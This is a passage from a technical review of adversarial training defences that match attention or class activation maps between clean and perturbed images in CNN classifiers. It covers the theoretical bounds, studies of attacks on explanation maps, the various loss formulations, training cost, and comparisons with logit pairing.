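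The results with the distract loss are the best evidence for the premise of map matching, because an attacker who only tried to move the map nearly always also changed the label. But they don't separate the effect of moving the map from the effect of changing the score. The map is a breakdown of the correct class's score and depends on the same activations and weights, so a perturbation that rearranges the map will usually change the score too. None of these experiments changed a map while keeping the rest of the network's activity fixed.

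### Different attacks do different things to the map

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares PGD with a pixel attack, which changes only a few pixels, but strongly. It presents Grad-CAM maps for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with separate maps for the correct class and the wrong class that the network chose.

As the premise suggests, the pixel attack moved the map of the predicted class either towards the changed pixels or away from them, while the map of the correct class changed little. PGD left the map of the predicted class in roughly the same region. It badly distorted the map of the correct class, and made the map of the wrong class resemble the correct class's original map. The network still responded to the same part of the picture but treated it as evidence for a different class.

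This matters for these defences because most of them train on PGD. But the evidence is weak, because Kotyan and Vargas judged the maps by eye and did not calculate how much they overlapped. The result also depends on which class the map is for, so the same PGD example can seem to support or contradict the premise.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided each adversarial image into small square regions. They removed the perturbation from one region at a time and measured how far the correct class's logit recovered and how far the wrong class's logit fell. They labelled a region as mainly suppressing the correct class if the recovery was at least twice as large as the fall, as mainly promoting the wrong class if the fall was at least twice as large as the recovery, and as balanced otherwise.

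In one example, an attack makes a network classify a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog. The part of the perturbation that suppresses the correct class lies on the dog's face, where the CAM for that class was strongest. The part that promotes the wrong class lies on the region that now supports the bullfrog label. When these two regions overlap, the perturbation can suppress one class and promote the other in the same place, so the label changes without the attention map moving much. These experiments establish which parts of a perturbation cause the error, but not that they cause it by shifting the map.

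### What a matched map guarantees

Many networks have the simple ending that CAM requires, in which a linear classifier receives only each channel's average over all positions. The classifier's output therefore depends on how strongly each channel is activated on average, not on where the activation occurs. The attention map adds up the channels at each position, so it preserves location but loses how much each channel contributed.

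In the earlier cat and dog example, swapping the contents of the two channels changed the label but not the squared-sum map, so a map-matching loss would be zero. A perturbation can also change the map without changing the label. Suppose the clean image produces a single response of 4, in the first channel at the top left, and a perturbation moves it to the bottom right of the same channel. The map changes from (16, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 16). The normalised distance between the two maps is $\sqrt2$, the largest possible, even though neither logit changes.

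Errors that leave the map unchanged are to be expected, because the squared-sum map records only the squared length of the list of channel values at each position. A list of the same length can point in any direction without changing the map. A last layer with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid outputs 4,096 numbers, but the map fixes only 64 combinations of them, one per position.

Any non-zero attention map at this layer is compatible with a wrong answer. To show this, we ignore the biases, which are constants the classifier adds to the logits, and assume that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU. Let $y$ be the correct class and $c$ any class that can score higher than $y$ on some image. Some channel must have a larger weight for $c$ than for $y$, because otherwise $y$ would score at least as high as $c$ on every image. For any non-zero map $F$, we can set that channel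 to $\sqrt{F(u,v)}$ at every position $(u,v)$ and all other channels to zero. The squared-sum map is then exactly $F$, and $c$ scores higher than $y$.

This construction is about activations, but an attacker can only reach activations that some image within the perturbation budget produces, and training might put the harmful activations out of reach. Matching maps at several layers restricts the attacker more than matching only the last layer's map, since each layer's output limits what the next can produce. In earlier layers, the position of a response can also affect the logits, because later convolutions combine neighbouring positions.

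### The exception: unnormalised class activation maps

A CAM is different, because it splits a class's logit into one contribution per position. With the constants included, the average of the map equals the logit minus its bias $b_c$:

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=z_c-b_c$$

If the CAM of a class is exactly the same for the clean and the perturbed image, so is the logit of that class. If this holds for every class, the label can't change. Perfect CAM matching therefore implies perfect logit pairing, but it is stricter, because the contribution of every position has to match as well as the total.

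Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, extended this to maps that match only approximately. Let primes mark the values for the perturbed image, and let $\Delta_c$ be the average absolute change in the CAM of class $c$:

$$\Delta_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\big|M_c(u,v)-M'_c(u,v)\big|$$

A logit can't change by more than the average change in its map. So if the attack turns the correct class $y$ into a wrong class $c$, the logit of $y$ has fallen by at most $\Delta_y$, and the logit of $c$ has risen by at most $\Delta_c$. Together these changes must close the gap between the two logits on the clean image, which gives

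$$\Delta_y+\Delta_c\;\ge\;z_y-z_c$$

If the correct class leads by 3, an attack can succeed only if the two maps change by a combined total of at least 3. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so an attacker can't avoid it with a larger budget. The bound also isn't very loose in practice. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the median change in the maps was 4.36 and the median bound was 3.54.

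The inequality needs both classes because an attacker can leave the correct class's map unchanged and close the whole gap by raising the wrong class's map. A check on only one map is therefore easy to evade. The maps must change for the label to change, but the regions they highlight don't have to move. For example, if the correct class's map shrinks evenly from an average of 3 to 1, and the wrong class's map grows evenly from 1 to 2, the label changes while both maps keep their shape.

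Normalisation removes the overall strength that the average depends on. Two maps with the same shape but different logits therefore become identical, and the logit can no longer be recovered from the map. Wu and colleagues' overlap measure has the same limitation because it only records which cells are strongest.

Because Grad-CAM applies a ReLU, an attack can also succeed without changing its maps. Suppose, again without biases, that the correct class has a CAM of (5, −1, 0, 0) for the clean image and (5, −9, 0, 0) for the perturbed one. Its logit falls from 1 to −1, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so both Grad-CAM maps are (5, 0, 0, 0). If another class has a CAM of zeros for both images, it now wins with a logit of 0, and its Grad-CAM map hasn't changed either. Many networks also have more layers after the last convolution. Grad-CAM's weights then describe only how the logit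 responds to small changes, and the map's average need not equal the logit even without the ReLU.

### Changing the label or the map alone

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed on real images that an attacker can choose the label and the explanation map separately. Their attack lowers the sum of two losses. One is small when the network predicts the attacker's target class, and the other is small when the explanation map resembles the attacker's target map. They ran it on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

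The attack on CAM fooled ResNet-50 every time when the target was the clean image's own map. The average distance per pixel between the clean and the attacked map was 0.05, compared with 0.22 for ordinary PGD. For Grad-CAM, the distance was 0.07 and the success rate was again 100%. Every attack on CAM also succeeded when the attacker instead chose a patch of random shape and position as the target, and the resulting maps were 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the clean image's map.

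Boopathy and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the inequality because the attack controls the map of only one class. They tried to build attacks that keep both classes' maps from changing and found this much harder, even with larger budgets. In the example they show, when they constrained only the correct class's map, the wrong class's map changed more than under ordinary PGD.

Ordinary attacks may change the attention map because their objective doesn't penalise it. They follow the steepest route to an error, which tends to change the map. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the explanation map, and this didn't lower the attack's success rate against an undefended network. Attention transfer uses channel sums instead of explanation maps, so whether attention maps are as easy to hold still needs separate testing.

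*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) had already done the reverse, by searching for the perturbation that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the pixels that mattered most, another shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates the map on a region the attacker chooses. The attacks could change the maps dramatically on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

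They suggest that this happens because the network's decision boundary has many bends. A small step can move an image past a bend, where the gradient points in a different direction, without crossing the boundary. Their maps came from gradients with respect to pixels, or from related methods, so the result doesn't directly apply to maps made from a layer's activations.

Boopathy and colleagues ran a similar attack on CAM, using a subset of ImageNet and a budget of 8/255. The rank correlation between clean and attacked maps was 0.673 for an ordinary network and 0.884 for one with adversarial training. CAM was much less fragile here. On handwritten digits, however, with a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network's correlation fell to −0.085. The objective used in adversarial training doesn't include maps, yet the training made them more stable. Stable maps can therefore be a result of robustness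 instead of its cause, so finding them in a robust network is weak evidence that they protect it.

Proving that the ranking of positions in an attention map is stable would not show whether attacks succeed by changing the map. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) introduces an algorithm that proves a lower bound on the robustness of a class activation map (CAM), measured by its top-ranked positions. An attacker can't reorder those positions with a perturbation smaller than the bound. But the logit depends on the map's values, which can change without changing the ranking.

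### Whether a penalty needs a guarantee

Defenders of map matching can reply that the method doesn't need a guarantee. Adversarial training works better than most alternatives, and it has no guarantee either, because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. The training loss in map matching also includes a term for the correct label, so the penalty on the maps is only one part of it. If ordinary attacks usually disturb the map, penalising the disturbance may prevent many of the easiest attacks. Those that remain may need a larger perturbation, possibly larger than the budget allows.

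Training experiments by Boopathy and colleagues give this reply some support. They trained networks on clean images with the usual classification loss plus a penalty on changes in the CAMs under attack. The wrong class an attacker will choose is unknown during training, so the penalty weights each wrong class by the probability the network gives it on the perturbed image. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for a narrow wide-residual network under 200 steps of PGD.

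| Training | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial training | 72.0 | 48.5 | 17.0 |
| Penalty on the correct class's map only | 68.5 | 36.0 | 6.5 |
| Penalty on both, perturbation chosen to change the maps | 73.5 | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| Penalty on both, perturbation chosen to raise the classification loss | 69.0 | 46.5 | 29.0 |

The penalty on one map has no guarantee, and an attacker can evade it by raising another class's score. It still raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 7.0% to 36.0%. At 8/255, the budget used in training, it was useless, while the penalties that covered both classes did better than adversarial training. We would expect this ranking from the inequality.

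The order didn't hold for a smaller network on the same data. At 8/255, its accuracy was 28.5% with adversarial training, 26.5% with the penalty on one map, and 21.5% with the penalty on both maps when the perturbation was chosen to change the maps. Each figure comes from only 200 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. The 17.0% for adversarial training in the table is also far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' larger network reached under 20 steps of PGD.

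These penalties used unnormalised CAMs, which determine the logits. Attention maps don't, so the penalties' success is little evidence about them. Even if matching attention maps improved robustness, that would not confirm that attacks work by moving the maps. Kannan and colleagues made a network more robust on handwritten digits by matching the logits of unrelated images, and an extra loss on the maps could also help for reasons that have nothing to do with where the network responds.

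## How is map matching added to adversarial training?

Boopathy and colleagues added their map penalty to training on clean images. Four other defences add one to adversarial training, which already produces the perturbed images that the penalty needs. A single update of the network has five steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images and run an attack, usually PGD, against the current network to get an adversarial version of each one.
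2. Pass the clean and the perturbed images through the network and keep the activation tensors of the chosen layers.
3. Turn each tensor into a map.
4. Measure the distance between each image's clean and perturbed maps, multiply it by a weight and add the result to the classification loss.
5. Compute the gradient of this total and update the network's parameters.

With $x'$ for the adversarial version of $x$, each update lowers

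$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\,D\big(F(x'),\,F^{*}(x)\big)$$

Here $F(x')$ is the map of the perturbed image, $F^{*}(x)$ is the target map, $D$ is a distance and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The network itself or a separate teacher computes the target, always from the clean image. After training, the network classifies images without computing any maps, so the method adds computation only during training.

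### Four versions of the loss

Wu and colleagues compare the Grad-CAM maps $g$ of the clean and perturbed images within one network. Their preservation loss is

$$L_p=\|g(x)-g(x')\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. They had also found that attacks succeeded more often on images whose maps covered the object poorly, so they added a rectification loss to make the maps more complete. It hides the strongest part of the map and measures how much the prediction changes:

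$$x^m=x\odot\big[1-\mathrm{Att}(x)\big]$$

$$L_r=-\Big[\big\|p(x)-p(x^m)\big\|_2+\big\|p(x')-p(x'^m)\big\|_2\Big]$$

$\mathrm{Att}(x)$ is 1 wherever the map, enlarged to the size of the image, is at least its average value, and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so $x^m$ is the image with the region where $\mathrm{Att}(x)$ is 1 set to zero. If the map covers everything the network relies on, hiding this region should greatly change the probabilities $p$, and training increases that change because of the minus sign. The total loss is $L_c+0.01\,L_r+0.01\,L_p$, where $L_c$ is a classification loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

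A network can lower the rectification loss without making its attention map more complete, by learning to change its answer whenever a large part of the picture is blank.

Goodman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, also use a single network, but they match attention maps, which refer to no class, and they do it at several layers. With $q_j$ and $q'_j$ for the flattened maps of the clean and perturbed image at the $j$-th layer, the penalty is

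$$L_{\text{map}}=\sum_j\left\|\frac{q'_j}{\|q'_j\|_2}-\frac{q_j}{\|q_j\|_2}\right\|_2$$

This is Zagoruyko and Komodakis's transfer loss with the perturbed image in the student's place and the clean image in the teacher's. The normalisation limits each layer's contribution to at most $\sqrt2$, so a layer with large activations can't dominate the sum. The full loss is $L+\alpha L_{\text{logit}}+\beta L_{\text{map}}$, where $L_{\text{logit}}$ is the logit pairing penalty. Goodman and colleagues argued that matching only a network's outputs is not enough, and that the maps of its important layers should match too.

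Li, Feng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, take the target from a teacher that has learned only from clean images and no longer changes. The student has the same architecture and starts with the same parameters. Both networks compute the Grad-CAM map of the correct class $y$, and the loss pulls two of the student's maps towards one of the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{map}}=\big\|G_y^{T}(x)-G_y^{S}(x')\big\|_2+\big\|G_y^{T}(x)-G_y^{S}(x)\big\|_2$$

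$T$ and $S$ mark the teacher and the student. Since the student begins as a copy of the teacher, the term for the clean image starts at zero and grows only if adversarial training changes the student's clean maps. The total loss also includes a classification loss on both clean and perturbed images, and logit pairing between the student's outputs for the two. Logit pairing matters more here than with a map that covers every class, because $L_{\text{map}}$ does not stop an attack from raising the score of a wrong class.

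Wang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *AGKD-BML*, also use a frozen teacher trained on clean images, but their map is simpler. It averages the channels of the last convolutional layer at each position:

$$\bar A(u,v)=\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}A_k(u,v),\qquad L_{\text{map}}=\big\|\bar A^{T}(x)-\bar A^{S}(x')\big\|_1$$

If the activations are never negative, this is Zagoruyko and Komodakis's plain channel sum divided by a constant.

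The rest of their method concerns classes that the network easily confuses. For each image, they find the wrong class with the lowest loss and run an attack towards it. They then pick a clean image from that class and attack it in the opposite direction. For example, one attack might push a cat towards "dog" while another pushes a dog towards "cat". The map loss applies to both pairs, and a triplet loss compares the features of three images in the layer just before the classifier:

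$$\big[d(e_a,e_p)-d(e_a,e_n)+m\big]_+$$

Here $e_a$ is the feature vector of the attacked cat, $e_p$ that of the clean cat and $e_n$ that of the attacked dog. The distance $d$ depends on the angle between two vectors, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The loss is zero once the attacked cat is closer to the clean cat than to the attacked dog by at least the margin $m = 0.03$. If those distances were 0.10 and 0.12, the loss would be 0.01. Wang and colleagues give this loss a weight of 2 and add a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors.

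| Defence | Source of the target map | Map type | Layer | Distance | Extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Same network, clean image | Grad-CAM | One, not named | Sum of absolute differences | Rectification |
| Goodman and colleagues | Same network, clean image | Attention map | Several | Euclidean, after normalisation | Logit pairing |
| Li, Feng and colleagues | Frozen clean teacher | Grad-CAM of the correct class | Topmost convolutional layer | Euclidean | Logit pairing |
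| Wang and colleagues | Frozen clean teacher | Channel average | Last convolutional layer | Sum of absolute differences | Triplet loss |

The choice of distance affects which changes to the map add most to the loss. Suppose one perturbation changes a four-cell map by (4, 0, 0, 0) and another changes it by (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum of absolute differences is 4 for both, but the Euclidean distance is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. A Euclidean penalty is therefore larger when the same total change is concentrated in one place. Normalisation probably matters more than the choice of distance. Only Goodman and colleagues' formula includes it, so in the other three defences a perturbation that weakens attention across the whole map without shifting it still adds to the loss.

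### A moving or a fixed target

When a single network supplies both maps, the target changes with every update, and the network can lower the penalty by making its clean maps less informative. For example, the last layer could respond equally strongly at every position, whatever the image, and distinguish classes only by the mix of channels. All normalised maps would then match perfectly. In a network that averages each channel over all positions before classifying, this need not reduce accuracy, so the classification loss does little to prevent it. The maps that Goodman and colleagues display still follow the outlines of flowers, so their network's maps did not become uniform.

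A frozen teacher rules this out, because the student can't change the target. But the teacher has to be trained first, and it isn't robust. Li, Feng and colleagues assume that its maps are reliable as long as it sees only clean images. That is plausible, since Cui and colleagues' student had already gained robustness from a teacher trained only on clean images.

Using a teacher also makes the link between the student's clean and perturbed maps less direct. Li, Feng and colleagues' loss compares both maps with the same target. If the maps are within distances $a$ and $b$ of that target, they are at most $a+b$ apart. Wang and colleagues compare only the perturbed image's map with the teacher's, so their map loss does not limit the distance between the student's two maps.

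There is evidence that this indirect matching can work without making a network's responses more stable. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, retrained several defences on CIFAR-10 and measured how similar each network's late features were for clean and perturbed images. Cui and colleagues' student had a slightly lower cosine similarity than plain adversarial training (0.924 compared with 0.942) but higher accuracy under AutoAttack (48.85% compared with 42.42%). If the same holds for maps, a student could become more robust by learning from a teacher's maps even though its own maps still changed under attack.

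### Which map should move?

A matching loss can shrink the distance between the clean and perturbed maps by changing either one. Suppose a cell has the value 4 in the clean map and 1 in the perturbed map. If the gradient flows through both maps, training pushes the two values towards each other, perhaps to 2.5, which improves the perturbed map but makes the clean one worse. A stop-gradient treats the clean value as a constant, so the loss pulls only the perturbed value towards 4. The clean value can still change indirectly because both maps depend on the same parameters.

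With a frozen teacher, the target map is constant, so the penalty changes only the student's map. The single-network losses of Wu and colleagues and of Goodman and colleagues contain no stop-gradient, so they pull the clean and perturbed maps towards each other.

Waseda and colleagues tested whether this does harm. They matched vectors of late features averaged over all positions, so their results apply to maps only by analogy. With $z$ and $z'$ for the clean and perturbed features and $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, the gradient of the matching loss splits into two parts:

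$$\nabla_\theta D(z',z)=\nabla_\theta D\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)+\nabla_\theta D\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big)$$

The part of the matching loss with $\mathrm{sg}(z)$ makes the perturbed features more like the clean ones, and the part with $\mathrm{sg}(z')$ does the reverse. Waseda and colleagues suspected that changing the clean features interferes with classification. They checked for gradient conflict, where a step that lowers one loss raises the other. With the ordinary matching loss, more than 40% of the parameters were in conflict. Conflict was strong when they used only the part that changes the clean features, and it eased when they used only the part that changes the perturbed features.

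Less conflict did not always mean a better network, however. These are their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for ResNet-18, a small residual network:

| Stop-gradient | Separate batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| Yes | No | 82.47 | 45.21 |
| No | Yes | 84.35 | 47.96 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51 | 49.30 |

On its own, the stop-gradient slightly lowered both accuracies. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which relies on the average and spread of the activations in each batch. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so shared normalisation layers produce mixed estimates that suit neither. The stop-gradient makes this worse because it removes some of the pressure to keep the two sets of features similar. Giving each kind of image its own normalisation layers during training improved the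 results, and the stop-gradient then helped too.

These layers have a large effect. Waseda and colleagues' complete defence reached 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% robust accuracy under PGD-20 when it used the normalisation layers for perturbed images. When they switched to the layers for clean images and left every other parameter unchanged, clean accuracy rose to 92.84% and robust accuracy fell to 1.98%.

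A teacher might also help because it is a separate network. It receives no gradients from the student and has its own normalisation layers, so it avoids both problems whatever the quality of its maps. When Waseda and colleagues used separate networks for clean and perturbed images, even their simplest matching loss gave better robustness. But the student networks of Li, Feng and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues also process clean images for their other losses, so a teacher may only partly solve the normalisation problem for them.

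The simplest loss gave a cosine similarity of 0.9985 between clean and perturbed features, the highest of all the methods compared, but its defence was mediocre (first row of the table). Waseda and colleagues' plots suggest that the network made its features similar partly by making the classes harder to tell apart.

Waseda and colleagues also varied which layers the loss covered. For ResNet-18, matching the last two groups of layers instead of the final layer alone raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.78% to 52.27%. For a larger wide residual network, the same change lowered it from 52.50% to 50.74%. Matching several activations within the last group worked well for both networks, and they concluded that the exact choice is not critical as long as the loss covers late layers. These results give little support to Goodman and colleagues, who differ from the other defences in matching maps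 throughout the network, although features without positions may behave differently from maps.

### What the attack tries to change

The map penalty acts only on the perturbations that the attack finds in the first step of the algorithm. Li, Feng and colleagues run seven steps of PGD on the classification loss. Wang and colleagues normally take two steps, towards the most easily confused class. Neither attack searches for the perturbation that changes the map most.

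Goodman and colleagues are less clear about which loss the attack uses. They put a total loss that includes both matching terms inside the maximisation of the min-max problem. Taken literally, this means the attack tries to change the maps and the logits as well as raise the classification loss. But the journal version, Li, Goodman and colleagues' *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2022), contrasts logit pairing with TRADES, which searches for the perturbed image that differs most from the clean one. This suggests that their own attack uses only the classification loss.

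Including the map term would make the penalty cover more of the perturbation budget, since it would reach perturbations that disturb the map without yet causing an error. It is uncertain whether this would help. When Boopathy and colleagues tried both kinds of attack with their penalty on two CAMs, the results differed by only two percentage points, and which attack did better depended on the budget. The two maps are identical at the clean image, so a smooth distance between them has zero gradient there. An attack on the map term alone could not move from that point, but a random starting point solves this.

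The strength of the attack matters more. In the 2018 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues trained with an attack that steps towards the least likely class, and they varied the number of rounds. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with a repeated form of the same attack:

| Rounds used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the repeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 80.85 | 71.5 |
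| 3 | 79.9 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 50.9 |

One round produced examples that were too weak to teach the network much. After three rounds, some of the images looked different from the originals, and Wu and colleagues think these images made training worse. They settled on two rounds and included the examples from both rounds in their losses.

Matching maps and masking images did not make up for training on a weak attack. The network that scored 71.5% on the attack it had trained against scored only 0.36% under PGD-20, though with a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. On handwritten digits, the method reached 71.60% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD when it trained on the least-likely-class attack and 90.09% when it trained on PGD.

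### Why Grad-CAM makes training slower

An attention map is a simple function of a layer's activations, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to train on it. A Grad-CAM map already contains a gradient. Its channel weights $\alpha_k^c$ are averages of $\partial z_c/\partial A_k$, and a change in the network's parameters alters both the activations and these weights:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big(\alpha_k^cA_k\big)=\alpha_k^c\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial\theta}+A_k\,\frac{\partial\alpha_k^c}{\partial\theta},\qquad
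\frac{\partial\alpha_k^c}{\partial\theta}=\frac1{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial^2z_c}{\partial\theta\,\partial A_k(u,v)}$$

The last expression is a second derivative. To compute it, the software runs a backward pass to obtain the map, then differentiates through that pass. Zagoruyko and Komodakis's gradient-based transfer has the same complication.

Schöttl (2020), in *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability*, measured how much a loss term that sharpens Grad-CAM maps slows ordinary training without attacks. For a 50-layer residual network, one pass through the training data took 4 minutes 35 seconds with the usual loss and 8 minutes 22 seconds with the extra term, about 1.8 times as long.

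The relative slowdown should be smaller in adversarial training, because the attack takes most of the time. Plain adversarial training with seven attack steps needs about eight forward and backward passes per image, seven for the attack and one for the update. If the update processes both a clean and a perturbed image, and each takes 1.8 times as long because of its map, the total rises to the equivalent of between ten and eleven passes, roughly a third more. If the attack also included the map term, all seven steps would need second derivatives, and training would take about twice as long as without maps. These are rough estimates from Schöttl's figures, but they are a good reason to leave Grad-CAM out of the attack.

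Some of this computation is avoidable. In a network with the simple ending that CAM requires, the channel weights for the last activation tensor are the classifier's weights divided by the number of positions, so a program can read them directly, without a backward pass or second derivatives. Schöttl's network had two more layers after the pooling, so he could not use this shortcut.

For other networks, *CAMAL* (2026), a method that trains networks to respond inside marked object regions, reduces the number of backward passes by summing the scores of all images in a batch and differentiating the sum once. Because differentiation is linear, this gives the correct gradient for each image, as long as no image's score depends on another image's activations. Batch normalisation in a later layer would break this condition during training.

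Matching attention maps adds very little time to adversarial training. Li, Goodman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. Plain adversarial training, logit pairing and map matching each took 2.6 hours. TRADES took 3.7 hours because it used ten attack steps instead of seven. Ordinary training took 0.4 hours, so the attack accounts for most of the training time in the other four methods.

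Wang and colleagues' method takes longer to train than its two attack steps suggest, because it attacks two images for each one in the training set and also runs the teacher. One pass through the data took 528 seconds, against 502 for plain adversarial training with seven steps. The full 200 passes took 29.3 hours, not counting the teacher's training. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because training time matters less than accuracy in security applications, and the finished network runs as fast as any other of its size.

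### Class-specific or class-independent maps

Wang and colleagues also compared kinds of map on CIFAR-10. Using Grad-CAM maps of the correct class as the target gave 59.06% accuracy, and maps of the wrong class gave 58.86%. Channel averages, which they adopted, gave 65.93%, and the average of the CAMs of all classes gave the highest accuracy, 66.55%. The figure for channel averages equals their PGD-20 result without the triplet loss, so the comparison appears to test the map loss alone.

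They argue that matching the correct class's map alone fails because an attack damages that map much less than it strengthens the wrong class's. Restoring it repairs only the smaller part of the damage and leaves the wrong class dominant. Matching the wrong class's map alone fails, they say, because the teacher's version of that map lies on the region containing the real object. The student therefore learns to draw evidence for the wrong class from that region, while the correct class's map goes uncorrected.

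The argument about the correct class fits the inequality for CAMs, which involves the maps of both classes. But the claim about where the damage occurs conflicts with Kotyan and Vargas's observation that PGD badly distorts the correct class's map. Neither description is well established, because Kotyan and Vargas's evidence was only visual, and Wang and colleagues support theirs with a single picture of a German shepherd that the network mistook for a planetarium.

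The comparison also omits a loss that covers the maps of the correct and wrong classes together, which is the case the inequality favours. Boopathy and colleagues' larger network did much better with a penalty on both classes than with one on the correct class alone. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against matching one class at a time, but less clear evidence against class-specific maps in general. Grad-CAM also discards negative values and may require second derivatives, either of which could make it harder to learn from than a channel average.

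The success of the averaged CAMs is hard to reconcile with the idea that maps help by preserving the evidence for each class. With $K$ classes, averaging the CAMs gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}M_c(u,v)=\sum_k\bar w_k\,A_k(u,v),\qquad \bar w_k=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}w_k^c$$

This is a weighted sum of the channels, with weights that do not depend on the class. Averaged over all positions, it equals the mean of the logits apart from a constant. Many sets of logits have the same mean, so even a perfect match would not determine which class has the highest logit. Matching the map with the highest robust accuracy guarantees no more about the prediction than matching a channel sum, so its benefit must come from some indirect effect on what the network learns.

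Wang and colleagues preferred channel averages because producing a CAM for every class takes a lot of computation, but the formula makes this unnecessary. Averaging the classifier's weights first and combining the channels once gives the same map with about as much computation as a channel average. Accuracy with channel averages and with averaged CAMs differed by only 0.62 percentage points, which is too little to favour either without repeated runs. The advantage over Grad-CAM is about seven points, but all four accuracy figures were measured under PGD, and the complete method's accuracy falls from 71.02% under PGD-20 to 37.07% under AutoAttack.

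## Does matching maps add robustness beyond matching logits?

Goodman and colleagues penalise differences in both the maps and the logits, as do Li, Feng and colleagues. The robustness of a network trained this way doesn't show how much matching the maps contributed. Logit pairing alone is simpler, because it doesn't require choosing a layer or type of map, so matching maps is worthwhile only if it adds robustness beyond logit pairing.

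If a clean image and its perturbed version had identical logits, they would get the same label, so matching their attention maps as well would add no robustness. But training only lowers the average difference between the logits, on the training images and for the perturbations that PGD finds. On new images, the remaining differences are large enough for attacks to succeed on about half of CIFAR-10. A map loss could help shrink these differences by giving earlier layers their own target, though matching maps doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

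Some researchers train one network to match logits and another to match attention maps, then compare them to see which target is better. Others add a map loss to a network that already matches logits. The second method tests more directly whether matching maps adds robustness, but the added loss also makes the total penalty stronger, which could affect robustness by itself.

### Maps instead of logits

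In *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) compared several targets within ARREST, a defence they designed to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. They suspected this loss arises because a network trained on adversarial examples from the start processes even clean images very differently from an ordinary network. On clean test images, the cosine similarity between the two networks' late activations was only 0.255.

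ARREST therefore starts with an ordinary network, which learns from clean images for 100 passes through the data. A copy of it then learns from ten-step PGD examples for another 20 passes, while the original stays frozen and serves as the teacher. The student minimises

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\,d\big(h_S(x'),\,h_T(x)\big),\qquad d(u,v)=1-\frac{|u^\top v|}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

Here $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the student's and the teacher's flattened activation tensors just before the final pooling. The distance $d$ is 0 if the two tensors have the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. During the first ten passes of fine-tuning, ARREST also uses noisy replay, which replaces an image's adversarial perturbation with random noise if the student's response to the clean image has drifted too far from the teacher's.

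To compare matching targets, Suzuki and colleagues left out noisy replay and changed what $h$ stands for. The attention map is the plain sum of the same layer's channels, divided by its length. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) for WRN-34-10, a large wide residual network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Matched quantity | Numbers per image | Weight λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
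|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.54 | 48.74 |
| Attention map | 64 | 2 | 87.70 | 49.05 |
| Logits | 10 | 1 | 87.45 | 49.62 |
| Full activation tensor | 40,960 | 50 | 88.52 | 50.20 |

Matching any of the three targets raised robust accuracy, but matching the attention map raised it least, by 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.88 for logits and 1.46 for the full tensor. Adding noisy replay to full-tensor matching raised clean accuracy to 90.24% and left robust accuracy at 50.20%. An ordinary network of this size has a clean accuracy of 95.37%.

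On 10,000 test images, a gain of 0.31 points is 31 images. If two networks gave different results on a tenth of the test set, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.3 points, so the gain from matching maps could easily be chance. Matching logits beat matching maps by 0.57 points, a little under two standard errors. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Suzuki and colleagues report no repeated runs. However, they also trained the full-tensor version with two other distance functions, and all three networks scored within 0.14 points of each other under AutoAttack, which suggests the variation between runs is fairly small.

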